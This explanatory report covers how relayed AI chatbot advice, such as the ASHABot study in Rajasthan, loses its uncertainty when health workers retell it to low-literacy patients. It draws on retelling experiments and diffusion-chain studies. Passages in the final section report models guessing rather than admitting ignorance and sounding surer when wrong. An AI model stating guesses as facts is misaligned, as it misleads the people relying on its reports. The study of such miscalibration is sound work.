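# How model uncertainty reaches people with low literacy through human intermediaries

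## What does it mean for a model's advice to be relayed?

A model's advice is relayed when one person asks an AI model a question and tells the answer to someone else, who acts on it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The person who asks is called the intermediary, and may be a village health worker or an agricultural adviser. The person who acts on the answer is the end user, typically a patient, parent or farmer. End users usually never see what the model wrote, and many could not read it. A doctor who looks up a dosage before advising a patient is also relaying information, but she can check it against years of training, while many of the intermediaries who now consult language models have had only a few weeks of training.

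In 2024, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues offered 20 village health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan a WhatsApp chatbot that they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*ASHABot*, 2024). A worker types or speaks a question in Hindi, or taps one that the chatbot suggests. Software transcribes any speech and translates the question into English. GPT-4 receives both versions, along with passages from a library of health documents, and composes an answer. The worker receives it in Hindi as text or audio, and can then relay it in conversation when she visits a household.

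Any of these steps can change the message. The transcription software once turned a worker's question about a newborn's slow breathing into one about a slow mother-in-law, because the Hindi words *saans* and *saas* sound nearly alike. GPT-4's answer began with a warning about the likely mistake. The final step varies most. One worker consulted the chatbot in the home of an anaemic pregnant woman and passed on the foods it listed. Another used it with two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would leave them infertile. She explained the chatbot's answer in her own words and also showed it to them on her phone, and both came for the injection the next morning. But showing the answer helps only people who can read it, so many households receive only the worker's spoken explanation.

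Some services don't use an intermediary. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes a Kenyan clinic network whose patients text about 15,000 questions a day directly to an AI-assisted system. This works for women who have a phone and can read the reply.

### The people in the middle

Community health workers are people, usually women, whom health programmes recruit from the communities they will serve. *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) explains that they receive basic medical training and follow approved protocols to assess and refer patients. Training lasts from a few weeks to two years, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Community Health Workers*. Governments are attracted to these programmes because they can train a community health worker much faster than a nurse. World Vision's *Community Health Workers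 Capacity Statement* (2026) cites a World Health Organization projection that the world will be short of 11 million health workers by 2030. Exemplars in Global Health puts the number of community health workers worldwide above five million.

India has more than a million community health workers called Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, each serving about 1,000 people. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) puts their initial training at two to four weeks, while Ramjee and colleagues put it at three to four. Each ASHA reports to an auxiliary nurse-midwife, who has 18 months of training and covers several villages. Of the 18 ASHAs whom Ramjee and colleagues interviewed, three had not reached tenth grade, nine had a twelfth-grade education and six had a university degree. Most could therefore read a chatbot's answer comfortably, but a few found written Hindi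 difficult.

Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers follow a national algorithm for common illnesses, which *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a limited, closed-ended decision tree. Using it trains them to look for a sign and take the matching branch. A worker can follow a model's advice in the same way if it is worded as "If the child stops drinking, refer her." If the model instead expresses its uncertainty as "about 7 chances in 10," she has to decide for herself which branch that belongs to.

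In farming, the corresponding intermediary is the extension agent, who brings farmers advice from researchers or government. Extension agents often have formal training in agriculture, but one agent commonly covers far more farmers than she can visit. Many programmes therefore add lead farmers, who learn a practice from the agent, try it on their own plots and teach their neighbours. Advice may thus pass through two intermediaries before it reaches the farmer who uses it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list primary health care and agriculture among the services that commonly reach villages through local agents.

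These people relay models' advice to end users largely because they were already working with them before AI tools arrived. They have the phone, speak the local language and already visit the house. AI tools are now becoming part of that routine. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) mentions screening for tuberculosis and monitoring newborns. But Nkosi (2026), in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*, reports that poor data, incomplete regulation and systems that cannot exchange information keep many community-health projects at the pilot stage.

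### An idea older than chatbots

Researchers described this arrangement before language models existed. In *Understanding and designing for intermediated information tasks in India*, Parikh and Ghosh (2006) used the term "secondary users" for people who have no direct access to a computer and reach information only through a proxy. The proxy filters what passes in both directions and may have power over the secondary user. Parikh and Ghosh warned that secondary users might never know the full range of what they could have asked or done.

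Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues (2010) studied the same thing in two Bangalore slums in *Intermediated technology use in developing communities*, and Sambasivan (2012) gives a longer account in *Production of Use*. She spent 110 hours with 22 domestic workers and concluded that "the user" had split into two people, an intermediary who operates the device and a beneficiary who wants the result. She found three forms of help. In proximate enabling, the intermediary works the controls and the beneficiary then uses the device herself, as when an employer dials a number and hands over the phone. In proximate translation, the beneficiary can operate the device but needs someone to read out what it displays. In surrogate usage, the beneficiary never touches the device, as when a charity worker looked up reproductive problems on medical websites, printed the pages and read them aloud to a group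 of women.

Relayed use of a language model is mostly surrogate usage, and what Sambasivan observed about it carries over. The women learned only what the charity worker had understood and could put into words, however accurate the website was. Less information was lost through printouts than through phone calls or word of mouth. The women also had to rely on memory, whereas an ASHA with a chatbot can reread the chat, unless she has cleared it to free space on her phone, as many in Rajasthan regularly did. Helpers also simplified on purpose. One man who fixed his neighbours' television reception told Sambasivan he left out the details because "It might have confused them." A health worker could likewise drop a caveat to spare a patient confusion.

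Today's end users are in a weaker position than Sambasivan's beneficiaries, who picked their own helpers, a grandson for the phone and a neighbour for the video player, and could try someone else next time. A mother does not pick her village's health worker, who may also have targets or payments that depend on what the mother decides.

### What a message can carry

The level of a message is what it claims, for example that rain will come early or that a child has pneumonia. Its reliability is how much a listener can trust that claim, as shown by the stated confidence, evidence or source. In experiments on word of mouth, retelling loses information about reliability faster than it loses the claim itself.

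A single answer can express uncertainty in several ways. It can give a probability. It can give a reason for doubt, which shows what information is missing and sometimes how to get it. It can also give a condition for acting differently, so the listener knows what to watch for and what to do if it happens. Such a condition is useful even to someone who has no idea how likely the diagnosis is.

Suppose a health worker describes a feverish girl to a model. The model answers that she probably has pneumonia (about 7 chances in 10), that it cannot be sure without a count of her breaths, and that she must go to the clinic if she stops drinking. "Probably" is a hedge, a word that marks a claim as uncertain. The remarks about breathing and drinking are caveats, which state limits or conditions. Pneumonia is a realistic choice. Okolo and colleagues built their study around it because it kills more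 young children than any other infection, and because community health workers know both the disease and how hard it is to diagnose.

The worker now turns to the mother. Three things she might plausibly tell her, also invented, are these:

| Retelling | What the mother hears | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "Your daughter has pneumonia. Give her this medicine." | The odds, the missing breathing count and the instruction about drinking |
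| Vague | "It may be pneumonia, but these machines make mistakes." | The odds, the instruction about drinking, and the specific reason for doubt, which gives way to a general one |
| Trimmed | "It is probably pneumonia. If she stops drinking, take her to the clinic." | The figure behind "probably", and the missing breathing count |

The flat retelling keeps the level but leaves out the reliability. If the girl does not improve, her mother has no reason to suspect that the diagnosis was wrong and no sign to watch for. The vague retelling sounds more honest but may be worse, because it leaves the mother with a doubt that nobody can resolve. The model had named a specific doubt that counting for a minute would reduce. The trimmed retelling is the shortest that still protects the child, although it also leaves out that a simple check was available.

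A worker can sometimes leave out part of the model's advice without harm. The remark about breathing, for example, is meant for her. If she counts the breaths, asks the model again and passes on the better answer, she is right to leave the remark out. Leaving it out does harm if she hasn't counted the breaths.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen. Suppose a model gives each of 100 feverish children 7 chances in 10 of having pneumonia. If about 70 of them have it, the model is well calibrated at that figure; if only 50 do, it is overconfident. Now suppose the model is well calibrated, but every worker uses the flat retelling and tells the mother that her child has pneumonia. That is false for about 30 of the 100 mothers, so the relayed advice is overconfident even though the model's was not.

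Discrimination is the ability to tell more certain cases from less certain ones. Suppose 40 of another 100 children have pneumonia. A model that gives every child a 4 in 10 chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. A better model gives 50 of the children a 7 in 10 chance, and 35 of them are ill. It gives the other 50 a 1 in 10 chance, and 5 of them are ill. This model is just as well calibrated, and it also separates the two groups. The vague retelling removes that separation, because "it may be pneumonia" is true of both groups and all the mothers hear it.

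If a worker always tells mothers in the sicker group of children "it is pneumonia" and the other mothers "it is not", she overstates the model's confidence every time but preserves the difference between the groups. That difference may be more useful than an accurate probability for deciding which child to take to the clinic today.

### Reading and counting

A mother who cannot read may still be able to use "7 in 10". Literacy is the ability to read and write, numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, and people can have one without the other. Sambasivan met a 49-year-old woman who could not read but could tell the time from a wall clock, though she could not set the alarm. Another woman wrote phone numbers on her wall but could not write the names beside them. The guidelines on design for rural users in the University of Washington slides also list numeric input and output as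 accessible.

Weighing a probability is much harder than telling the time. A person can copy a phone number just by recognising digits, but to understand "7 in 10" a mother has to imagine ten similar children and accept that hers may be among the other three. Educated people get this wrong too, so illiteracy alone is no reason to leave out the probability. But a mother's ability to dial a phone doesn't show that she can use a probability.

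### Why the developer may not see the loss

When a developer checks a model's logs to learn how people use it, the "user" recorded there is the intermediary. Over 107 days, the ASHAs in Rajasthan sent the chatbot 1,761 messages. They tapped 1,040 of these from its list of suggested questions, so more than half the record lacks even the worker's own wording, let alone the mother's. Nurse-midwives who received the questions the chatbot could not answer complained that details were missing too. A worker would ask about a dose without saying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn. The chatbot also followed a fifth of its answers with a poll asking whether the answer had helped, and 95.7% of the workers' replies were "yes". The researchers learned about retellings only by interviewing people.

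Formal evaluations tend to stop at the written answer. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions that 101 Rwandan community health workers had recorded in their own language, Kinyarwanda. For about 500 of these questions, experts graded answers from five models and from local clinicians on 11 five-point scales. The models outscored the clinicians on every scale, and the best model averaged 4.49. The graders seemed to prefer the models' full, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones, and the clinicians scored poorly for leaving out important information. But a health worker might pass on all of a clinician's two sentences and only part of a model's two paragraphs, and grades for the written text can't show whether that happens. Rutunda and colleagues caution that human factors,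 such as workers not following the advice, could stop good answers from improving care.

Menon and colleagues' study in Rwanda gets closer to the patient by giving a model recordings of real consultations. The model returns a referral decision, a management plan and five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, which a panel of doctors judges. For good ethical reasons, none of this reaches the patient, so the study doesn't show how a worker would interpret the ranked list when visiting a mother at home. Research on these tools has a similar emphasis. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes earlier work as concerned mainly with accuracy, explainability and information retrieval.

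In the invented case, the log would contain a question about a feverish child, the model's careful answer, including the odds and both caveats, and perhaps a thank-you from the worker. The log would be the same whether the mother heard the flat retelling or the trimmed one.

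## How much of a claim's reliability survives word of mouth?

In the most direct experiments on this question, about a tenth of the information about a claim's reliability survived one retelling, compared with about two-thirds of the claim itself. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had people listen to economic forecasts about house prices and pass them on in voice messages. They measured what other people believed after hearing either the original or a retelling. More than 5,000 people took part across several variants, and the main figures also appear in an earlier version, *Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2024). Retelling house price forecasts differs from passing on advice about a sick child, but the design separates loss of the claim from loss of information about its reliability, which would be hard to do in a village.

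### How the experiments worked

In the main experiment, 540 American adults acted as intermediaries. Each listened to two recorded opinions, one after the other, each lasting a minute or more. One was about house prices in a large city and the other about the revenue of a large retailer. The researchers withheld the names, New York and Walmart, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge or look up the answer. Each participant then recorded a voice message retelling each opinion.

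The researchers varied the level and the reliability of the prediction independently. For level, the speaker predicted either faster or slower growth. For reliability, in about half the recordings they changed only the hedges and statements of confidence, so that "might" became "will certainly" and "I am not at all confident" became "I am highly confident". In the other half, they also changed the speaker's whole manner. The reliable speaker was fluent and cited 20 years in the industry and a set of analysts' reports. The unreliable speaker stumbled and credited the reasoning to a friend whose cousin or uncle, the speaker wasn't sure which, was an economist.

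One reteller in ten could win $20, and the chance of winning depended on how closely the message matched the original in its effect on listeners' beliefs. Retellers therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating. The instructions told them to pass on everything that would influence how people change their beliefs, and only people who understood this rule could take part.

For each topic, another 1,510 people listened to either the original or one person's retelling, and they knew which it was. They then gave their own forecast, said what they thought the original speaker had predicted, and estimated the chance that this prediction would come within one percentage point of the truth, which was the measure of reliability. The researchers paid for forecasts that matched what happened over the following year. Beliefs about the speaker had no answer to check against, so half the listeners could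 instead earn money by guessing how others had answered. Paying for these guesses made almost no difference to the results.

### What listeners lost

Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers usually vary) among people who heard the originals, and by 0.88 among people who heard retellings. Graeber and colleagues put the loss at 34% of the original effect. Switching from an unreliable speaker to a reliable one moved beliefs by 1.18 standard deviations in the originals and by only 0.12 in the retellings, a loss of 91%. (The rounded effects give slightly different percentages.) Retellings therefore retained 66% of the effect of the forecast's level and 9% of the effect of the speaker's reliability. Measuring retention in this way could also be useful for testing models whose answers people retell.

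Part of the problem was that most retellings left out reliability. Two human coders and GPT-4 each checked the transcripts. Depending on the judge, 87% to 95% of retellings stated the level, but only 30% to 45% contained anything about reliability, even counting a lone "might". The average retelling had 114 words, about half as many as the original. The longest tenth were about as long as the originals, yet fewer than 30% of those mentioned reliability, so lack of time doesn't explain the omission. People who talked for longer mostly added more of the speaker's arguments, about mortgage rates or building permits.

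Retellings that left out reliability account for only 30% to 50% of the gap between the loss of reliability and the loss of level. Even when the coders agreed that a retelling said something about reliability, listeners lost about 70% of the reliability, compared with 28% of the level in retellings that stated the level. One of the original speakers used about a dozen hedges in a minute of talk. Retellers who kept some hedges still dropped many, and the fewer they kept, the more reliable the forecast seemed to listeners. One "maybe" in a retelling is therefore poor evidence that the listener has understood how doubtful the claim is.

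Retelling still lost most of the information about reliability when speakers used numbers. In a further experiment with 181 retellers and 834 listeners, speakers gave a figure for the forecast, such as 8%, and said they were either "more than 90%" or "only 10%" confident. About half the retellers now mentioned reliability, but only a quarter repeated the confidence figure. The loss of level fell to 13%, an imprecise estimate, while the loss of reliability stayed at 89%. The figures had made the difference between reliable and unreliable speakers much clearer to people who heard the originals, so more information was lost when retellers left it out. If health workers retell in the same way, a mother may not hear the "about 7 chances in 10" that a model wrote.

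In the regression results, changing only the hedges and confidence statements moved direct listeners' beliefs about reliability by 0.69 standard deviations. Changing the speaker's manner and credentials as well moved them by 1.49. Retelling removed about 90% of either effect. A language model usually writes just as fluently when it is guessing as when it is right, so its hedges are probably closer to the weaker signal, from wording alone, and give the intermediary less to notice.

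### Weak claims sound stronger and strong claims weaker

On average, listeners thought the forecasts were about as reliable after retelling as before. But weak forecasts now seemed more reliable than they were, and strong ones less reliable, by similar amounts.

Graeber and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A listener starts from a default belief about how reliable such forecasts are, and adjusts it towards what the message suggests. The noisier the message, the smaller the adjustment:

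belief = default + w × (reliability as heard − default), where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance in reliability among the original forecasts, and N is the variance of the noise that retelling adds. With no noise, w is 1 and the listener takes the message at face value. If N is nine times V, w is one-tenth, which is roughly what the reliability results imply. For level, a loss of about a third means N is about half of V. The model fits the pattern, but that doesn't prove that listeners reason this way. Some may have found a garbled message hard to interpret and fallen back on a middling answer.

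The two losses combine when listeners form their own forecasts. People who heard the originals changed their forecasts about twice as much for a reliable speaker as for an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings changed them by about the same amount for both. Reliable forecasts lost about half their influence, and unreliable ones lost almost none. Retelling made the unreliable forecasts less clear and therefore less persuasive, but it also removed the warnings that would have made people discount them.

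Suppose a model answers that one child almost certainly has pneumonia and that another possibly does. If health workers retold the answers as these participants did, both mothers would hear something close to "probably". The first might wait when she should go to the clinic, and the second might stop looking for another cause. If a survey asked mothers how much they trusted the advice, the average could still be sensible, but it wouldn't show that the difference between the near-certain answer and the tentative one had been lost.

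In a later version of *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) describe the gap as "more than twice" rather than about three times. They also report that the loss makes decisions based on the retellings substantially less efficient.

### Why people leave reliability out

The retellers seem to have known that reliability mattered. After the main experiment, the researchers asked a third of them how much passing on each kind of information would raise their chance of a bonus. The average answer was 71% for level and 68% for reliability, and even people who had left reliability out put it at 66%. In another third, 64% admitted that they hadn't passed reliability on. Of the remaining third, 90% could still answer questions about how the bonus worked.

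The researchers then changed how they paid retellers, telling 501 new ones that other people would score their messages on how fully they conveyed the original. Half of this group also learned that level and reliability would count equally in the scoring. Paying for reliability helped modestly, but listeners still lost about a third of the level and 70% of the reliability.

People can describe reliability well when that is their only task. The researchers also tested whether reliability is harder to put into words than level, by letting 97 people choose which of the two to be judged on. Of these, 62% chose reliability, and on average the group rated it slightly easier to convey than level, both before and after recording. Nearly everyone then passed on whatever they had chosen.

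The retellers still knew how far to trust the forecast but had left that out of their messages. In the main experiment, they answered the same questions as listeners a few minutes after recording. Their answers distinguished reliable from unreliable speakers as well as those of people who had just heard the originals. Psychologists call this a difference between cued recall, where a question prompts the memory, and free recall, where it has to come to mind unaided. A health worker who leaves out how sure the chatbot was may likewise be able to answer correctly if the mother asks.

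In the last test, 244 retellers received equal payment for level and reliability, along with reminders to convey both. They answered extra questions about what they had to convey, and before each recording they had to tick both "level" and "reliability" on a list. The recording page repeated the instruction in large red letters. Nearly 80% of their retellings mentioned reliability. The loss of reliability was 39%, compared with about 65% among people who had the same payment but no reminders.

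| Experiment | Retellings that mention reliability | Level lost | Reliability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 30–45% | 34% | 91% |
| Forecasts with figures | about 50% | 13% | 89% |
| Payment for full content | 30–40% | 34% | 70% |
| Payment plus reminders | nearly 80% | 53% | 39% |

The reminders closed the gap between the loss of reliability information and the loss of the forecast itself, but partly because people conveyed the forecast less clearly as they talked more about reliability. Listeners could again tell a weak forecast from a strong one, yet they changed their own forecasts less overall. For a health worker, that could be a bad trade-off if the mother comes away understanding the doubt but unsure what the diagnosis was. The experiment also can't show whether the red text, the tick-boxes or the extra questions caused these effects, which matters to anyone who wants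 to build a similar cue into a model's answer.

More encouragingly, with reminders, weak forecasts sounded as weak after retelling as before, and only strong ones were still distorted. Graeber and colleagues suggest that signs of weakness may be easier to pass on once people have reliability in mind, though all retellings may simply have sounded less reliable.

### Rare questions and generic words

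Graeber and colleagues use research on associative memory to explain why a claim comes to mind so much more easily than its reliability. A cue, such as a question, brings back memories that resemble it, but other similar memories compete with the one a person needs. Psychologists call this interference. Information about reliability may both resemble the cue less and be more subject to interference.

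People seldom prompt a speaker to recall how reliable a claim is. The researchers used a language model to search 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversations and found 70,974 questions. Only 102 were about how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand, two were about this. Someone who has been asked "what did the doctor say?" all their life, but almost never "how sure was she?", has had little practice in recalling the doctor's certainty.

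Indirect cues seem to help people pass on a claim's reliability. About a quarter of the questions contained a hedge or some other sign of reliability, and the replies to these were about 10 percentage points more likely to contain one too. This is only a correlation, since everyone tends to hedge on some subjects. The main experiment is a cleaner test because each reteller heard two forecasts. When one contained words about certainty or uncertainty, people were about 10 points more likely to mention the reliability of the other. The extra words mostly matched the forecast being retold, so the cue had reminded people of something they knew. Similarly, economic segments on American cable news reflected the uncertainty in newspaper reports more closely when the same channel had used a lot of uncertain language the day before.

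The evidence on interference is more indirect. "Maybe" and "I'm quite sure" fit almost any claim, while a detail like a fall in building permits belongs to one particular argument. In the British conversations, phrases about reliability were about 40% more similar to each other in meaning than phrases that made claims. That leaves more room to confuse reliability statements with one another, but it doesn't show that people left them out because of such confusion.

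If interference does matter, some of a model's caveats should survive retelling better than others. "It is probably pneumonia" contains a generic hedge that the worker has heard many times. "If she stops drinking, take her to the clinic" describes a particular child doing a particular thing, which makes it more like the arguments about building permits that retellers remembered to include. This is a prediction, since the experiments on forecasts did not test conditional advice of this kind, but it is useful for anybody designing the model's answers.

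### Longer chains and growing alarm

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment on what happens when a message passes through many people. In April 2013, the researchers set up 15 chains of about ten people each in Germany. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles for and against triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The conversations were open and had no time limit, so people could ask questions.

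Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. Seven new pieces appeared, and two of those lasted to the end. The chains also ended up on different topics, with one focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones, so they made up a growing share of what people passed on. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the original number of alarming statements remained by the tenth conversation, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on relatively more of the alarming statements, although the correlation was modest. Listeners shifted their views a little under halfway towards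 the tone of what they heard.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, found something similar with written messages. They ran 14 chains of eight positions each, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, starting from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. At each step, roughly a third of the statements disappeared and more than four in ten became distorted. Messages about nuclear energy grew more negative along the chain. For food additives, which people dreaded less, the change was not statistically significant, but readers of both kinds of message ended up more worried than they had started.

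They also split each chain into two branches at the sixth position and reintroduced the original articles in one, giving them to the participant along with the previous person's message. Distortion fell to 20% in that branch, compared with 61% in the other, but the messages about nuclear energy stayed about as negative. An ASHA who rereads a chatbot's answer before a second visit may likewise correct the details she gives a patient without removing alarm that already exists.

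These results differ from those of Graeber and colleagues, whose retellings pulled beliefs towards the middle, probably because listeners started with different views. People don't have strong feelings about revenue growth at an unnamed retailer, so when a message loses information, the listener falls back on a neutral view. People had never heard of triclosan, but they already worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics. Their average concern before the experiment was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moussaïd and colleagues simulate their chains with an equation of the same form as the one above, in which a listener moves part of the way from a starting view towards the message, so people who start out worried stay worried when the message loses information.

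The studies also measured different things. "Triclosan is dangerous" is a level, and the general tone of a message is a kind of level that survives retelling. Neither chain study measured how certain the speakers sounded, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 91% loss. Together, the studies suggest that a listener is likely to learn whether the news is good or bad, but much less likely to learn how well founded it is. If the chatbot in Rajasthan had mentioned a rare side effect of the contraceptive injection, the two women who feared the injection might have heard about the side effect without hearing that it was rare.

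The length of the chain matters most where advice passes through more than one intermediary, such as an extension agent and then a lead farmer. If every retelling kept the same shares as in the main experiment on forecasts, two retellings would keep about 44% of the level and less than 1% of the reliability. The shares may vary between retellings, as in the triclosan chains, where information disappeared fastest near the start. But *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) models such chains mathematically, and in its model a lost signal never comes back, because the next person has nothing to pass on. Likewise, a lead farmer who never heard that the forecast was doubtful can't restore that caveat unless there is another source to check.

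### Doctors, interpreters and press officers

If the loss comes from how memory works, it should also appear among professionals. Doctors brief each other on their patients when they change shifts, and information lost in these handoffs is a known source of clinical risk. Graeber and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that the certainty of a diagnosis is especially likely to go missing. They also cite a better documented case from government, the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. A RAND retrospective concluded that the executive summary left out several of the full report's qualifiers, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the hierarchy.

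That case resembles the flat retelling, but its cause may be different. The people who wrote the summary had the full report in front of them, so forgetting is a weak explanation. Press officers who summarise scientific papers also have the source at hand, so if they drop caveats, pressure for a clear story is a more likely reason. If the memory account is right, a medical interpreter who translates a sentence or two at a time should keep more hedges than someone who summarises a whole consultation afterwards. A health worker may relay an answer in any of these ways, by translating it as she reads it out, summarising it with the phone in her hand, or recalling it at the next house.

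### From house prices to a sick child

There is no good reason to expect the 91% figure to hold in a village. The retellers were literate Americans, and about 60% had a university degree. They retold each forecast once, to strangers who could not reply.

A better educated intermediary may pass on a diagnosis more accurately but leave out the doubt just as often. The evidence is indirect, because the retellers took a short test of abstract reasoning, which doesn't measure schooling. The regression tables imply that listeners lost about 25% of the level when the reteller had scored above the median and about 54% when the reteller had scored below it. For reliability, the losses were about 89% and 92%.

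Familiarity with the subject might help more. A community health worker knows far more about pneumonia than most people know about the housing market, and she may recognise which caveat matters. In Jagiello and Hills's chains, people who said they knew more about the topic passed on a smaller share of negative statements and changed their own minds less. This gives some reason for optimism, but knowing about nuclear energy is a different skill from noticing that a chatbot is unsure.

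Having the text also helps when the worker uses it. Participants in the forecast experiments spoke from memory after hearing two recordings, while an ASHA can open the chat and read from it. But she may be speaking hours later, about several patients, in a dialect the chatbot does not use, whereas the experiments involved no translation and a delay of only a few minutes.

A real end user can also ask questions. Since retellers remembered the reliability when the researchers asked about it, asking "is it certain?" might recover much of what the first telling left out. But people hardly ever ask, at least in British conversations, and a mother may be even more reluctant to question a health worker whose help she depends on. The triclosan chains show that being free to ask doesn't by itself keep a message intact.

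The experiments also required everyone to pass the message on. A health worker might decide that an uncertain answer isn't worth mentioning, and then the mother would hear neither the claim nor its uncertainty. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), in *Endogenous Transmission*, describe a follow-up in which 300 people heard forecasts with high or low uncertainty and then chose whether to record a message. The public registration gives the design but no results.

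Trust may be the most important difference. Listeners in the experiments knew nothing about the speakers and had to judge them by their words, but a mother has usually known her health worker for years. When the message no longer conveys how reliable the model's answer is, she will probably rely on her trust in the worker instead. Suppose she gives the worker's advice an 80% chance of being right by default, and the retold message moves her estimate only a tenth of the way from there toward the model's actual reliability. She would then rate a guess that is 30% likely to be right at 75%, which is 45 points too high, and a firm answer that is 90% likely to be right at 81%, which is 9 points too low. Where people trust the intermediary, retelling may therefore inflate weak advice much more than it weakens strong advice.

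## Do models state their uncertainty, and keep it when they simplify or translate?

In the forecast experiments, the original speakers made clear how certain they were, and that information was lost later. A health worker who consults a model may get less of it from the start, because the model may present a guess as a fact or use "probably" too loosely to be informative. If software then simplifies or translates the answer, a hedge can disappear before she sees it. In studies from 2026, leading models differed more than tenfold in how often they guessed, and simplifying medical text for patients changed its certainty in roughly one in eight to one in four sentences.

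### Guessing and declining

The simplest way to signal doubt is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares models, tests how often they do this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions in fields that include health and law. The firm's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know.

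Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, the two lowest of any model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had a rate of 50%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

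These rates leave out correct answers, so 50% doesn't mean half of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score implies it got about 65 of every 100 questions right and about 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong. If a health worker passed on every definite answer to questions like these, she would be wrong about one time in five with Claude and one time in 14 with Gemini, although Claude would give her more correct answers. Everyday health questions are probably easier, since Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could already answer.

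Which model suits a worker better depends on what happens when the model declines to answer. In Rajasthan, questions the chatbot could not answer went to nurse-midwives, who might know. Where there is nobody to ask, a worker may prefer a model that gives its best guess, provided it labels the guess as one.

The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than the model it replaced. A health programme that upgrades its model can't assume the new one will answer "I don't know" as often as the old one.

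None of this measures hedged wording. The test suits questions with a known answer, such as the right dose of a drug. When the model gave the feverish girl about 7 chances in 10 of having pneumonia, there was no known answer for it to retrieve. Its answer was useful only if "probably" and "7 in 10" reflected how likely pneumonia was.

### What a model's "probably" is worth

People disagree about how likely "probably" is. A model may use the word differently from its readers but still use it consistently. A reader could then learn what the model's words mean, much as a patient learns that a particular doctor's "slight discomfort" means pain. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility on 13 models, using 11 sets of questions.

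They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how many of the extra answers contradicted the sentence. If none did, they scored the confidence as 100%; if half did, 50%. They then averaged the scores for all the sentences in which the model had used a given hedge, such as "it is likely that". This average measures the model's confidence when it uses the hedge, regardless of how people would interpret the phrase.

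Average confidence was similar across different hedges. Liu and Cohan found that the spread of these averages, as a fraction of their mean, ranged from 0.08 for two Gemini models to 0.29 for a small Llama model. For a model whose hedges average 80% confidence, that is a typical difference of 6 to 23 percentage points, although its confidence in individual answers could fall almost anywhere from 0 to 100%. Larger models used each hedge more consistently across subjects, but their hedges differed less from each other.

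A reader could learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly". Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a stable order across subjects when Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge. When they removed those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model, though it did not fall for a much smaller Qwen model.

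If the model's gradations of uncertainty carried little information, a worker loses little by turning every hedge into "maybe". Dropping the hedge altogether is a worse mistake, because it removes the distinction between hedged and unhedged statements, which is the only one the models made fairly reliably.

A programme also could not easily give workers a table that translates a model's hedges into percentages. An average calculated on one set of questions missed the model's confidence by 8 to 16 points on similar questions and by 12 to 29 on a different set. A table based on general-knowledge questions might therefore be quite inaccurate for questions about childhood fevers. Liu and Cohan also tested older models than Artificial Analysis did in the fall. They measured consistency, which is a weaker standard than correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as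 fully confident.

Models also differ widely in how well their wording reflects whether they are right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, examined five commercial models and found gaps of up to 44% between stated confidence and accuracy. Some models used strengthening and weakening phrases almost perfectly, while others sounded surer when they were wrong. The subject and the earlier conversation affected how much a model hedged, which is a reason to check any model on the questions health workers really ask.

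### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose the model's first answer does express the right amount of doubt. A programme may still ask a model to shorten it, put it in plainer words or turn it into a message for patients. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured what such rewriting does to the certainty of a text. If c is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

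δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

and "certainty distortion" is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. The measure treats a rewrite that sounds too certain and one that sounds too doubtful alike, though the researchers also count the two separately. It has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

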